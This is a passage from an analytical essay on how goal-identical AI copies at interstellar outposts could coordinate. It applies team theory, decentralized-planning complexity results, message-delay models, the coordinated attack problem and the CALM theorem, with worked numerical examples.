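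These results concern the hardest cases, and many real decisions are easier. Psy-Kosh's problem takes only two sums to solve. The founders could also work out a plan once, before launch, and install it in every copy. Copies that make their own plans later have to start from the same beliefs. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that an agent that decides to become updateless should do so from the beliefs it has at that moment. Two outposts that became updateless after seeing different evidence would then start from different probabilities and might choose incompatible plans.

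### When copies form a team

Copies can be sure of acting as a team if they meet four conditions:

1. They agree on which outcomes and gambles are better, even after names, places and dates replace "I", "here", "now" and "my principal".
2. They start from the same probabilities, so that any two copies with the same evidence have the same beliefs.
3. Each copy does its part in whichever plan for the whole group best serves the goal, judged by those starting probabilities. If the best plan is too hard to find, they all use the same method to settle on a good one, and they break ties in the same way.
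4. Each copy knows that the others meet these conditions, knows that they know it, and so on.

If the first two conditions hold, all copies would assign the same value to any given plan for the group, so none would have a reason to resist a plan that another thought best. The other two conditions ensure that all copies carry out the same plan. New copies of one original could meet all four conditions, but might stop meeting them as they learn. They would then face what economists call a team problem, in which several agents share one goal but have different information.

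## What does coordination cost when copies want the same thing but know different things?

In economists' team problems, the members share a goal and the same starting beliefs, but each controls something different. Radner (2018) places the theory of teams between the theory of one person deciding under uncertainty and game theory, where players may want different things. Jacob Marschak introduced team theory in the 1950s, and he and Radner set it out in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972).

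Arrow (1982) describes the problem in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*. Each member of a team makes certain decisions. The payoff is the same for everyone and depends on all of those decisions and on facts that nobody knows at the start, although the members agree on how likely each possibility is. Each member then learns some of the facts, and the "information structure" specifies who learns what. A member's decision rule specifies what it will do for each thing it might learn, such as "if the reservoir is less than half full, stop the turbines". The problem is to choose everyone's rules in advance to make the average payoff as high as possible.

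Economists have long compared the members of a team to machines. Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, imagined an engineer programming a set of computers joined by channels of limited capacity. Thomas Marschak (2006), in *Organization Structure*, compared loyal team members to "well-programmed robots". Human managers don't automatically act as a team, so Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, worked out pay rules that would lead a conglomerate's managers to report accurately and decide as if they were one. Goal-identical copies would not need these pay rules. But they would still need resources to observe their surroundings, send each other messages and work out what to do, and they would do worse whenever one of them acted without knowing what another had seen.

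### Rules that nobody can improve alone

In Arrow's example, several managers each control a different resource. They can contribute it to a joint product that needs equal amounts of every resource, or use it on their own for something less valuable. Each manager knows only how much of their own resource they have.

Suppose one outpost mines metal, another makes fuel, and a shipyard turns a tonne of each into something worth 1. Any metal or fuel that arrives without a match is wasted. A tonne of either is worth 0.3 if it stays at home. Each outpost's supply is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 tonnes, and neither can learn the other's supply before it ships.

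If neither outpost ships anything, they earn 3.00 on average, since each has 5 tonnes on average. Neither can do better by changing its rule alone, because whatever it shipped would go to waste. But shipping everything would earn them 3.33 on average.

Arrow proved that under the best rules, every manager contributes what it has up to a common ceiling and keeps the rest. Raising the ceiling slightly above *y* tonnes makes more of the joint product only if both outposts have more than *y*, which has probability (1 − *y*/10)². Each outpost that has more than *y* loses 0.3 per tonne of the increase, so the average combined loss is 0.6(1 − *y*/10) per tonne. The gain and the loss are equal when 1 − *y*/10 = 0.6, so the best ceiling is 4 tonnes.

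| Rule | Average value |
|---|---|
| Both ship nothing | 3.00 |
| Both ship everything | 3.33 |
| Both ship up to 4 tonnes | 3.69 |
| Both know both supplies and ship the smaller amount | 4.33 |

Neither outpost can improve on a common ceiling alone, whether it is 0 tonnes, 7 tonnes or anything in between. If the metal outpost never ships more than 2 tonnes, for example, a third tonne of fuel would be useless. So showing that each copy's rule is the best reply to the others proves little, as Psy-Kosh's deciders found when they all said yes. Copies that choose a plan for the whole group would pick the ceiling of 4, but if they instead improved their rules by trial and error, one outpost at a time, they might never get away from 0.

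The remaining difference, between 3.69 and 4.33, comes from not knowing the other outpost's supply, not from the choice of rule. Greater loyalty would not reduce it.

### Copies that all choose the same task

Identical copies can also fail to divide work between them, a problem that differently built team members might avoid. Suppose two copies wake up at an outpost where the antenna and the reactor both need repair, and each can do only one job. If they run the same deterministic program on the same inputs, they must do the same thing. If both go to the antenna, nobody repairs the reactor, even though both want both jobs done and each can predict exactly what the other will do.

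To take different jobs, the copies need some input that differs between them. A serial number would be enough, with a rule that copy 1 takes the first job on the list and copy 2 takes the second. The plan that sends outpost 1 to star A and outpost 2 to star B also works, because each copy knows which outpost it is at.

Choosing at random works less well. If ten copies each pick one of ten jobs at random, the chance that nobody picks a particular job is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so on average they do only six or seven of the jobs. Each copy also needs different random numbers. Computers often calculate "random" numbers from a starting value, and copies with the same starting value get the same numbers.

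Serial numbers can also fail if somebody copies a system that is already running. Copy 7 and its duplicate would both remember being number 7, so both would do the seventh job. Whoever makes the duplicate has to give it a new number before it starts work. Renumbering takes far less effort than employing inspectors, but it is needed because the copies are identical, and making their goals even more alike would not remove that need.

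Outposts at different stars will usually have different surroundings, so copies there are less likely to do the same thing by accident. If one copy sees smoke from the reactor, it can go there without consulting a list. But the other copy hasn't seen the smoke, so it has to guess where the first has gone.

### Two outposts with different local conditions

Suppose two outposts make pipes and exchange spare parts. Each chooses how much wider or narrower than a standard width to make its pipes. We call these choices *a*₁ and *a*₂, where 0 means the standard width. Based on local conditions alone, the best choice would be θ₁ for the first outpost and θ₂ for the second. θ₁ and θ₂ are independent, and each follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. Each is therefore between −1 and 1 about two-thirds of the time, and its square averages 1.

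The copies at both outposts want to make the same loss as small as possible:

(*a*₁ − θ₁)² + (*a*₂ − θ₂)² + *k*(*a*₁ − *a*₂)².

The first two terms are the loss from pipes that don't suit local conditions. The last is the loss from pipes that don't fit each other, and *k* is how much the outposts depend on each other.

If each outpost knows both θ₁ and θ₂, they can find the best widths by setting the two derivatives of the loss to zero:

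*a*₁ − θ₁ + *k*(*a*₁ − *a*₂) = 0 and *a*₂ − θ₂ − *k*(*a*₁ − *a*₂) = 0.

Adding these equations gives *a*₁ + *a*₂ = θ₁ + θ₂, and subtracting them gives *a*₁ − *a*₂ = (θ₁ − θ₂)/(1 + 2*k*). With *k* = 1, for example, the outposts make pipes whose widths differ by only a third as much as local conditions would suggest. Putting these widths back into the loss gives *k*(θ₁ − θ₂)²/(1 + 2*k*). The average of (θ₁ − θ₂)² is 2, so the expected loss with full communication is

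2*k*/(1 + 2*k*).

If the outposts cannot communicate, the first knows θ₁, but this gives it no information about θ₂, so it can plan only for the second outpost's average width. If that average is 0, the first outpost's choice affects the expected loss only through (*a*₁ − θ₁)² + *k**a*₁², which is smallest at *a*₁ = θ₁/(1 + *k*). The second outpost reasons the same way. Both rules give an average width of 0, so each outpost's assumption about the other is correct.

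To compare this rule with simpler ones, let each outpost act on a fraction *c* of its local information, so that *a*ᵢ = *c*θᵢ. The expected loss is then

2(1 − *c*)² + 2*kc*².

If both outposts follow a fixed plan and make standard pipes whatever they observe, *c* = 0 and the loss is 2. If they act only on local information, *c* = 1 and the loss is 2*k*. The best rule without communication has *c* = 1/(1 + *k*) and a loss of 2*k*/(1 + *k*).

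| Interdependence (*k*) | Full communication | Best rule without communication | Fixed plan | Wholly local action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 20.00 |

The loss from being unable to communicate is the difference between the second and third columns, which is 2*k*²/((1 + *k*)(1 + 2*k*)). When *k* is small, this is close to 2*k*², so making the outposts a tenth as interdependent makes the loss about a hundredth as large. At *k* = 0.01, the loss is 0.0002. This supports Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's picture of colonies that keep the same goal and never communicate, as long as the colonies have little effect on one another. When *k* is large, the loss approaches 1, and the best silent rule is hardly better than a fixed plan.

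The trap in the shipyard example can't occur here. The pipe loss is smooth and bowl-shaped, so if neither outpost can lower it by changing its own rule, changing both rules together can't lower it either. The shipyard's payoff has a sharp ridge, where both must change together to improve it. The best rules for the pipe are also unusually simple, because each multiplies an observation by a constant. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* credits Radner with an early proof that linear rules like these are among the best whenever the unknowns follow normal distributions and the loss is quadratic, as it is here.

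In this example, the benefit of identical goals depends on how much of the loss from mismatched pipes each outpost would otherwise bear. Suppose *k* = 1 and each outpost cares only about how well its pipes suit local conditions. Each then acts wholly on local information, for a total loss of 2.00, and a shared goal reduces this to 1.00. If each selfish outpost instead bears half the loss from mismatched pipes, it acts on two-thirds of its local information. The total loss is then 1.11, and a shared goal reduces it by only 0.11. Once the goals are the same, communication reduces the loss by another 0.33.

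Shared goals also make messages believable, as with the buyers of pumps. An outpost that bore only half the loss from any mismatch would gain by exaggerating how wide its pipes need to be, so that the other outpost would move further towards it. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, by Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, studies this problem in firms whose division managers care about their own divisions and send messages that cost nothing.

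### Keeping to a plan or adapting to conditions

At Kodak, several groups once designed the parts of a camera at the same time from the same basic design. They made changes, many of them improvements, without telling each other, and the parts usually didn't fit together. *Adaptive Organizations* (Dessein and Santos, 2006) takes this case from a management book to illustrate a general choice. An organisation can keep everyone to an agreed plan, which makes them predictable but wastes what they learn, or let them adapt and then spend time and money keeping their work consistent.

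Their model is a team model, so everyone in it wants the organisation to succeed. The organisation has *n* tasks and gives each employee *t* of them. Each task has a main action that should suit local conditions, and other actions that should match the main actions of the other tasks. Messages between employees get through with probability *p*. If φ is the importance of suiting local conditions and β the importance of matching, each employee should act on this fraction of what they know locally:

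φ / [φ + β(*n* − *t*)(1 − *p*)].

With two tasks, two employees, no communication, φ = 1 and β = *k*, the fraction is 1/(1 + *k*), the same as for the pipes.

The formula also covers larger organisations. Suppose 1,000 outposts have one task each, matching other outposts matters as much as fitting local conditions, and no messages get through. If every outpost has to match all the others, each should act on only a thousandth of what it knows, which is practically the same as following a fixed plan. If nine messages in ten get through, the fraction rises to about a hundredth. An outpost that has to match only one neighbour should act on half of what it knows, even without messages. So a large organisation of copies could ignore nearly everything its members learn because each member affects so many others.

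Dessein and Santos found that organisations tend towards one of two extremes, either narrow jobs with strict rules and little communication, or broad jobs with a lot of freedom and constant communication. Compromises tend to do worse, because good communication is most useful to people who are free to act on it, and that freedom is most useful to people who can keep their work consistent. In one of their numerical examples, as communication takes fewer resources, an organisation with twelve tasks switches abruptly from one scripted task per worker to six tasks per worker with perfect communication. In another, making the tasks more interdependent first leads the organisation to put more resources into communication, but beyond a certain point it gives up on adapting and puts in less.

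Some evidence suggests that real organisations behave like this. Dessein and Santos cite a 1976 study of 197 work units in an employment agency, which found that units relied on meetings when their work was unpredictable and on rules when it was predictable. But these units were made up of people in one agency, who could meet whenever they needed to.

Giving one worker several tasks avoids the messages that separate workers would have to exchange, and an outpost can do something similar by making all the parts that have to fit together. In the model, however, people with broad jobs need more training or take longer over each task. A copied AI that already had all the skills of the original might need much less extra training or time. Copying may therefore reduce the need for coordination by making it easier for each outpost to be self-sufficient, which has little to do with the copies' goals.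 Outposts would still have to coordinate on jobs that none of them can do alone, such as deciding which should send a ship to a star between them.

### How hard is it to find the best rules?

The pipe problem can be solved in a few lines of algebra because each outpost acts once and the loss is quadratic. Real outposts would act many times, and each action would change what the others observed later. The standard mathematical model of such problems is the *Markov decision process*, in which the world moves from one state to another with probabilities that depend on the actions, and each step yields a reward.

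In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013; journal version 2002), Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman studied Markov decision processes in which several agents share one reward but make different observations. They asked how hard it is to tell whether any set of rules earns at least a given total reward within a fixed number of steps. With one agent who sees the whole state, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, which grows only as a power of the problem's size. With one agent who sees part of the state, the known exact methods can take exponential time. With two or more agents who see different parts, the problem is NEXP-complete. No method can solve every case in polynomial time, and the hardest cases probably take doubly exponential time, which grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ.

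Mathematicians have proved that no fast method exists for this problem. Most hardness results, including Tewolde and colleagues' proof of NP-hardness for forgetful players, leave open the possibility of one.

The proof uses a game played on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, with a few types of tile and rules about which types can go next to each other. Each of two agents privately learns the position of one randomly chosen square and has to name a tile for it. They lose a point if their tiles could not both belong to one valid tiling of the grid. If both have the same square, they must name the same tile, and if their squares are neighbours, the tiles must fit. Agents who could tell each other their positions would only need to find two suitable tiles. Agents who can't must agree beforehand on a valid tiling of all million or so squares to be sure of never losing a point. The game has a short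 description, because ten binary digits are enough to specify a row or a column, but the plan it requires is very large.

Copies that could not consult each other might need a plan just as long, and sharing a goal would not shorten it.

The theorem applies only to finding the exact best plan in the worst case. The tiling game has about a trillion possible pairs of positions, so a plan with one badly placed tile would lose only a few times in a trillion games, but it still counts as a failure in the proof. The theorem is therefore not evidence about whether good plans are easy or hard to find, though the results on forgetful players suggest that they may be hard to find.

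Many shared-goal problems have some structure that makes them easier. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) identified classes of these problems that range from the full difficulty of NEXP down to problems with fast solutions. They focused on agents whose actions don't affect each other's surroundings or observations, and on tasks with a definite goal to reach, and they gave two fast algorithms that find the best plan for useful classes of such tasks. Communication can improve the agents' performance, but it did not change the worst-case difficulty of any class they considered, and it requires a planner to decide what each agent should say as well as what it should do.

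*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) summarises the current state of these results and adds that no algorithm can find the best plan in every case for problems with no final step. This is already true for a single agent with a partial view, so it is not an argument against dividing a civilisation among many copies.

Human organisations have the same planning problem and also have conflicting goals, yet most get by with plans that are far from the best. Copies could too, as long as they all settled on the same plan. The complexity results are therefore only weak evidence that copies would coordinate badly, though they do give good reason to doubt that coordination would be perfect.

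### Why a large team may lose very little

The best evidence in favour of copies comes from research on large teams. In Groves and Radner's model, many enterprises use a scarce resource. Each manager knows how productive their enterprise is and makes some decisions locally, while a resource manager knows the total supply and divides it up. The resource manager announces a price, each enterprise replies with the amount it would want at that price, and they exchange no other messages.

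Groves and Radner compared this single exchange with one in which everybody learns everything. The team's total loss from using the simpler method stays within a fixed limit, however many enterprises it has. If that limit were 5, the loss per enterprise would be at most 0.5 with ten enterprises and 0.005 with a thousand. With no messages, the total loss grows at least in proportion to the number of enterprises, so a larger team doesn't reduce the loss per enterprise. In a large team, a small amount of communication therefore achieves nearly as much as unlimited communication.

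Arrow and Radner (1979), in *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams*, asked how much a team loses when managers make local decisions using only local information. Their team runs many processes, such as factories, and the output of each depends on the resources it receives, its own manager's decision and chance. The resource manager always knows everything about every process. Arrow and Radner compared a team whose process managers also know everything with one whose process managers each know only about their own process. They found that in a large team, the process managers' extra information is worth approximately nothing per process.

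This is because chance variations cancel out in a large group. Suppose each outpost needs an average of 100 tonnes of fuel a year, with a standard deviation of 10 tonnes. The average across 100 outposts has a standard deviation of only 1 tonne, and the average across 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.1 tonnes. A manager can therefore predict almost perfectly how scarce fuel will be without hearing from anyone.

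The same thing happens in the pipe example if each outpost's pipes have to match the average width across the whole group instead of one partner's pipes. Each outpost's loss is then (*a*ᵢ − θᵢ)² plus *k* times the square of the difference between its pipe width and that average, and the whole group's loss from silence is never more than *k*²/(1 + *k*)². With *k* = 1 and 1,000 outposts, this limit is 0.25 in total, or 0.00025 each. If the same outposts formed 500 separate pairs, as in the original example, each pair would lose 0.33, for a total of about 167. The loss from silence is therefore much smaller when an outpost depends on a large group than when it depends on what one particular neighbour is doing.

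A team can manage with even less central control. In Groves and Hart's *Efficiency of Resource Allocation by Uninformed Demand*, each firm calculates a single request using only local information. Firms then take exactly what they asked for until the supply runs out, and latecomers get nothing. As the number of firms grows, output per firm still approaches the most any method could achieve, provided the requests are suitably calculated.

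These results depend on assumptions that outposts might not satisfy. Arrow and Radner assumed that the processes vary independently and all follow the same probability distribution. Artstein and Wets (1989) report in *Decentralized Allocation of Resources Among Many Producers* that Arrow and Radner gave an example showing that they could not simply drop this assumption. Artstein and Wets replaced it with a weaker one, roughly that no tiny group of producers can account for a large share of the possible profits.

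They also showed what can go wrong without it. Suppose one producer turns a unit of some resource into 3 units of output, while every other producer turns it into 2. The best plan is to give everything to the exceptional producer, for an average output of 3. A plan based on the typical producer yields only 2, so a team of any size loses a third of its possible output. An outpost that made a rare discovery would be an exception like this, and the others would lose a great deal by not hearing about it. Variations also wouldn't cancel out if a fault in the original AI's design affected every copy in the same way.

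Tiny losses per process can add up to a large total across many processes, although in Groves and Radner's model even the total stays limited. Distance is a more serious reason to doubt that Arrow and Radner's result applies between stars, because their resource manager knows the present state of every process. A manager 20 light-years from an outpost would know only what the outpost needed 20 years ago, and anything it sent would take at least another 20 years to arrive.

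## How much can outposts coordinate when messages take years?

If a headquarters on Earth runs an outpost *L* light-years away by reading its reports and sending back orders, each order is based on information that is 2*L* years old by the time the order arrives. The harm from this delay depends on how quickly conditions at the outpost change.

### What orders from Earth are worth

In the pipe-making example, the best width for an outpost's local conditions, θ, has mean 0 and variance 1. Now suppose θ changes over time, and its values *s* years apart have a correlation of exp(−*s*/τ). The larger τ is, the more slowly conditions change. After τ years the correlation is 0.37, and after 3τ years it is 0.05.

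Headquarters should not simply order the width that the outpost last reported, because conditions have probably moved back towards the average since then. Its best order is the reported width multiplied by exp(−2*L*/τ), which leaves an average squared error of

1 − exp(−4*L*/τ).

At 4.2 light-years, with τ = 10, the error is 0.81. Taking the report at face value would raise the error to 1.14, which is higher than the error of 1 from ignoring all reports and making standard pipes. An outpost that measures θ and decides for itself has no error.

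| One-way delay | τ = 10 years | τ = 100 years | τ = 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a year (roughly the East India Company's) | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 4.2 years | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 20 years | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.08 |

Central command could therefore still work for things that hardly change in a century, but not for most daily business. An employer who distrusts the local staff may accept old information to keep control, but goal-identical copies remove that reason for deciding things centrally.

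Copies can keep several outposts consistent with each other without orders from Earth. If the outposts send each other the reports they send to Earth, each copy can work out what headquarters would have ordered. It can do this no later than the order would arrive, because a signal sent by way of Earth never arrives before one sent directly. Headquarters is useful only if it has more computing power than the outposts or knows something they don't.

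### Two outposts with old news of each other

Suppose two outposts *L* light-years apart report to each other constantly. Each knows its own θ today and the other's θ from *L* years ago. Each can predict part of the other's current θ from the latest report it has received, and this part has variance ρ², where ρ = exp(−*L*/τ). The rest is news that hasn't arrived yet, with variance 1 − ρ².

Both outposts know both predictions, so they can deal with the predictable parts as if they had full communication. They have to deal with the rest as if they had none. The two parts are independent, so the losses add up to

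2*k*[ρ²/(1 + 2*k*) + (1 − ρ²)/(1 + *k*)].

With *k* = 1, the loss is 0.67 under instant communication and 1.00 under silence. Delay puts it somewhere in between:

| Distance between outposts | τ = 10 years | τ = 100 years | τ = 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 light-years | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 20 light-years | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 light-years | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

If Earth were 4.2 light-years from both outposts and chose both widths, the loss with τ = 10 would be 1.75, about twice what the outposts lose by deciding for themselves.

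The loss levels off at 1.00 as the outposts move further apart, because they can always ignore messages that are too old to be useful and use the best silent rule. However large *k* is, the loss stays below 2, because they can always make standard pipes.

This limit depends on local conditions always returning to the same average. If θ instead drifted at random, its variance growing by 0.2 every year, the loss due to delay with *k* = 1 would be *L*/15, which is 0.28 at 4.2 light-years and 67 at 1,000. Well short of 1,000 light-years, the outposts would do better to stop exchanging parts. They would lose the benefits of exchange, but distance would no longer add to their losses.

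Some losses also build up while a message is travelling. If one outpost discovers how to raise output by 10%, an outpost 20 light-years away goes without that gain for 20 years, which adds up to two years' worth of output. At 10,000 light-years, the loss is a thousand years' worth.

The limit also fails when a mismatch is irreversible and does far more harm than a badly fitting pipe. If two outposts each start a dangerous experiment that is safe only when one of them runs it, they may have no later chance to adjust.

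### Delay inside a large organisation

Processing reports takes time, which adds to the light delay. Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, asked whether this processing time limits the size of an organisation. They set incentives aside, as team theory does.

In one model, a firm has *n* customers and must forecast total demand every period. It can hire as many clerks as it likes, and they can work in parallel, but someone has to combine their results. If each step combines two numbers, ten steps can combine at most 1,024. A large firm therefore can't use recent news about every customer in its forecast, because including recent news about some leaves less room for recent news about others.

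Mergers can create this delay. Suppose each of *n* firms has to choose the better of two projects. With enough staff, they can all finish in one period. If they merge and look for the best *n* of all 2*n* projects, the comparisons take more than log₂ *n* periods, which is about ten for a thousand firms.

Whether delay limits size depends on how much errors cost and on how the customers' demands are related:

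| Cost of a forecasting error | Customers' demands | If processing is instant | If processing takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square of the total error | Share unpredictable changes | Size is limited | Size is limited |
| Square of the total error | Independent | Size makes no difference to average cost | Size is limited |
| Depends on the error per customer | Noisy versions of one common trend | Larger is better | Larger is better |
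| Depends on the error per customer | A mixture of common and separate trends | Larger is eventually better | Size is limited in some cases |

When demands are independent, delay limits a firm's size if old information eventually becomes useless and a firm of at least one size can do better than by making the same forecast every time. As such a firm grows, its average cost approaches what it would be with no information.

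When there is one common trend, a large firm can copy a small firm's forecast and scale it up. It needs no more data and spreads the cost of the forecast over more customers, so delay does not limit it. Outposts that all needed to know the same slowly changing fact could benefit in the same way.

Distance makes the problem worse for outposts than for clerks. Doubling the number of customers adds only one step for the clerks. But if outposts are spread evenly through space, a civilisation with a thousand times as many is ten times as wide, so messages take ten times as long to cross it.

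The limit applies to how much an organisation decides jointly, because Van Zandt and Radner treat each joint decision as a separate firm. They point out that a large firm that exactly copied several small ones would become several small firms. Splitting up this way would hardly matter for goal-identical copies, which could divide a galaxy into a million regions that never consult each other and still all pursue one goal.

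Regions could also decide some things locally and leave others to a higher office. *Structure and Returns to Scale of Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation* (Van Zandt, 2002) studies hierarchies in which each office divides resources among the offices below it. Lower offices deal with fewer units, so they can use fresher information. If offices cost nothing to run, delay alone does not limit the hierarchy's size, because adding an office at the top always brings some benefit. Running costs do limit it, because the top office's information eventually becomes too old for the benefit of its decisions to cover those costs.

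In the model, an office with *s* subordinates is worth σ²(*s* − 1)*b*ᴸ, where σ² measures how much conditions vary, *b* is the correlation between conditions in one period and the next, and *L* is the total age of the office's information. Suppose σ² = 1, *b* = 0.9 a year, and an office with ten subordinates costs 0.1 to run. The office is worth having only if 9 × 0.9ᴸ is more than 0.1, so its information can be at most about 42 years old. If reports and decisions each cross the same distance, the office can serve outposts up to 21 light-years away. If conditions changed twice as fast, with *b* = 0.81, this distance would halve. Van Zandt likewise found that the best hierarchies are smaller and less centralised when conditions change faster.

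### Why no exchange of messages can make agreement certain

Some joint actions are worthless or harmful unless everyone takes part. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analyses a well-known example, the coordinated attack problem. Two generals camp on separate hills. If both attack, they win, but if only one does, that one loses. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture, and neither will attack unless sure the other will too.

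General A proposes an attack at dawn. B receives the message, but A can't know this, so B sends a confirmation. B can't know whether the confirmation has arrived, so A has to confirm it, and so on. No number of messages is enough. If some number were just enough, whoever sent the last one would attack without knowing whether it had arrived. The other general would have to attack even if it hadn't, so the last message would be unnecessary. The same argument removes every earlier message, including the proposal itself, so B would have to attack without ever hearing of the plan. Generals who insist on certainty therefore never attack, even if every messenger gets through.

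Outposts can't gain common knowledge of a new plan by sending each other unreliable messages. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses prove that if messages can go missing, they cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without them. But copies can leave Earth with common knowledge of their goal and their original plans if someone installs it in them beforehand.

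The difficulty comes from uncertain delivery, not from long delays. If everybody knows that a message always takes exactly ten years, its contents become common knowledge ten years after it is sent. If the travel time varies a little, the contents can still become common knowledge, provided that the outposts share a clock and messages are dated and always arrive within a known limit. Astronomers can predict a signal's travel time between two stars very well, so interstellar messages have more predictable arrival times than couriers at sea. The main danger is that they might not arrive.

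Perfect clocks are impossible in practice, so Halpern and Moses define weaker forms of common knowledge, such as everyone learning a fact within a certain interval of each other. A one-second gap makes no difference to outposts that plan to start a project in the same year.

Near-certainty is also much easier to reach than certainty. In *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026) examined a method that George Varghese and Nancy Lynch devised for coordinating an attack when an opponent can block any message. One side secretly picks a random number from 1 to *R* and includes it in its messages. Over *R* rounds, each side counts how many levels of "they know that we know" it has reached, and attacks only if its count reaches the number. The two counts never differ by more than one, so the chance that only one side attacks is at most 1 in *R*. Lehnherr and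 Rajsbaum proved that no method can do better. For outposts ten light-years apart, cutting the risk to 1% would take a hundred rounds, or a thousand years.

Coordination is harder when an opponent picks which messages to block. If each message instead has an independent 1% chance of failing, sending it three times leaves a one-in-a-million chance that it never arrives. AI copies that want the best average result would accept that risk and start work. The generals' problem rules out guaranteed agreement, but it is weak evidence that outposts would often fail to act together.

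Choosing between rival proposals takes time even if every message arrives. Suppose two outposts ten light-years apart each propose a new standard for pipes in the same year. If they exchange proposals and use the same rule to choose between them, they agree after ten years. Human governors who wanted different standards might need several rounds of bargaining, each taking 20 years. Identical goals avoid the bargaining, but each outpost still has to wait ten years for the other's proposal.

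### What copies can do without waiting

Computer scientists have a theorem about which tasks need this kind of waiting. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) illustrates it with two similar tasks. In the first, several computers look for a deadlock, a circle of programs that are each waiting for the next. A computer can report a deadlock as soon as it finds one, because no further news could make the circle disappear. In the second, computers look for stored data that no program uses any more, so that they can delete it. A computer has to hear from all the others before it deletes anything, because any of them might still be using the data.

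A task is monotone if new information can add to earlier conclusions but never overturn them. The CALM theorem states that a task can be done consistently without coordination if and only if it is monotone. Its original proof covered a particular kind of database program. *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency* (2025) gives a more general proof.

"Someone has launched a ship to this star" is a monotone conclusion, meaning that later news can't overturn it, so an outpost that learns it can act at once. "Nobody has launched a ship to this star" is not monotone, because news of a launch may still be on its way. An outpost can often avoid this problem by choosing what to record. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe an online shopping basket that keeps one growing list of items added and another of items removed. Computers that receive the same changes in different orders end up with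 the same basket. Outposts could keep lists of claims and withdrawn claims in the same way.

Voting can save time too. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) gives an example in which three voters choose between two candidates. Once two ballots for the same candidate have arrived, the third cannot change the result. If three outposts voted on the design of a shared telescope, an outpost could start building once it had two votes for the same design, without waiting for the most distant outpost.

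An irrevocable choice between alternatives, such as electing a leader, does need coordination. But Hellerstein shows that an earlier stage can make all the necessary choices, so later stages need no coordination. For outposts, the earlier stage could be a plan the founders settle before launch, when all the copies are in the same place. The plan could include dates as well as places. If it calls for adopting a new standard in the year 5000, every outpost with a good clock can switch that year without sending a message.

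No founder could foresee everything, so the plan would also need rules for handling surprises. *AGI and Lock-in*, for example, proposes preset algorithms for settling differences, but doesn't describe them. Once the copies had exchanged their records, such rules would have to give every copy the same answer, regardless of the order in which the records arrived.

The rule "whoever launched first keeps the star" would have to specify whose time counts, such as time as measured from the Sun. If two outposts ten light-years apart launch within ten years of each other, relativity allows observers moving at different speeds to disagree about which launch came first. With that specified, copies could settle the claim without a judge, but the losing ship would still have made a wasted journey.

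### Sharing out stars

A map that assigns every star to one outpost prevents such waste, but it also prevents one outpost from helping when another has no ship to spare. Suppose a star ten light-years from each of two outposts is worth 1 once settled, a ship costs 0.3, and each outpost has an 80% chance of having a ship ready. The outposts are also ten light-years from each other, and they could follow any of these plans:

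| Plan | Average value |
|---|---|
| Only outpost 1 may send a ship | 0.56 |
| Each sends a ship if it has one | 0.48 |
| Outpost 1 has first claim, and outpost 2 sends a ship if it learns ten years later that outpost 1 did not | 0.67, less the cost of settling late |

The last plan gives the same result as instant communication, except that the settlers sometimes arrive ten years later. If the colony will last a million years and is equally valuable in each year, those ten years are worth 0.001% of the total. Waiting for a message therefore loses very little value when what is at stake will last a very long time.

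Outpost 1 would have to give up its claim for good when the deadline passed. Otherwise it might find a ship a year later, launch it, and meet outpost 2's ship at the star. The plan also has to cover lost messages. If outpost 2 treats silence as permission to go, and 1% of messages fail, the average loss from wasted ships is only 0.002.

### Building together

Suppose messages between two outposts take ten years, and each outpost must build half of a telescope that is useless unless both halves are built. If outpost 1 already knows that outpost 2 will have the materials, it can set a start date at least ten years ahead without waiting for a reply. If outpost 2 might not have them, outpost 1 should wait 20 years for an answer, because otherwise it might build its half for nothing.

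The copies can choose between these options by comparing their average results. Suppose half a telescope takes 1 unit of resources to build. If there is a 1% chance that the other half will never exist, starting early wastes 0.01 units on average. If the chance is 50%, it wastes 0.5 units, and waiting is probably better. Two copies with the same information would agree about this.

### Answering a threat

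Waiting is much more dangerous when somebody else can act first. Attackers traveling at 90% of the speed of light would take about 22 years to reach an outpost 20 light-years away. A warning sent as they leave would arrive only about two years before them. Even if they traveled at half the speed of light, the outpost would get just 20 years' notice, and any help from the place that sent the warning would have to travel as far as the attackers.

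Each outpost would therefore need its own defences and the authority to use them. Identical goals make this safer, because an outpost wouldn't want to attack its neighbours. Torres worries that colonies would mistake each other's defences for preparations to attack, but this would be much less of a concern if each knew that the others still had the same goal.

False alarms would remain a problem. Suppose a thousand outposts each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm in any century, and the plan is for any alarm to set off an irreversible response everywhere. The chance of at least one such response per century is then 63%. Waiting for a second outpost to confirm the alarm would reduce the danger but might use up the warning time. A better plan would let an outpost protect itself immediately but require confirmation before it did anything irreversible.

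### When contact ends for good

Copies separated by the largest distances would eventually lose contact, however patient they were. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) examines the limits that physics puts on what we can ever observe or affect. The universe's expansion is accelerating, so light sent today will never reach galaxies that are now more than about 16.6 billion light-years away. This limit exists only if the acceleration continues (*The Expanding Universe*, *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics*, 2025), as it does in the standard model of cosmology.

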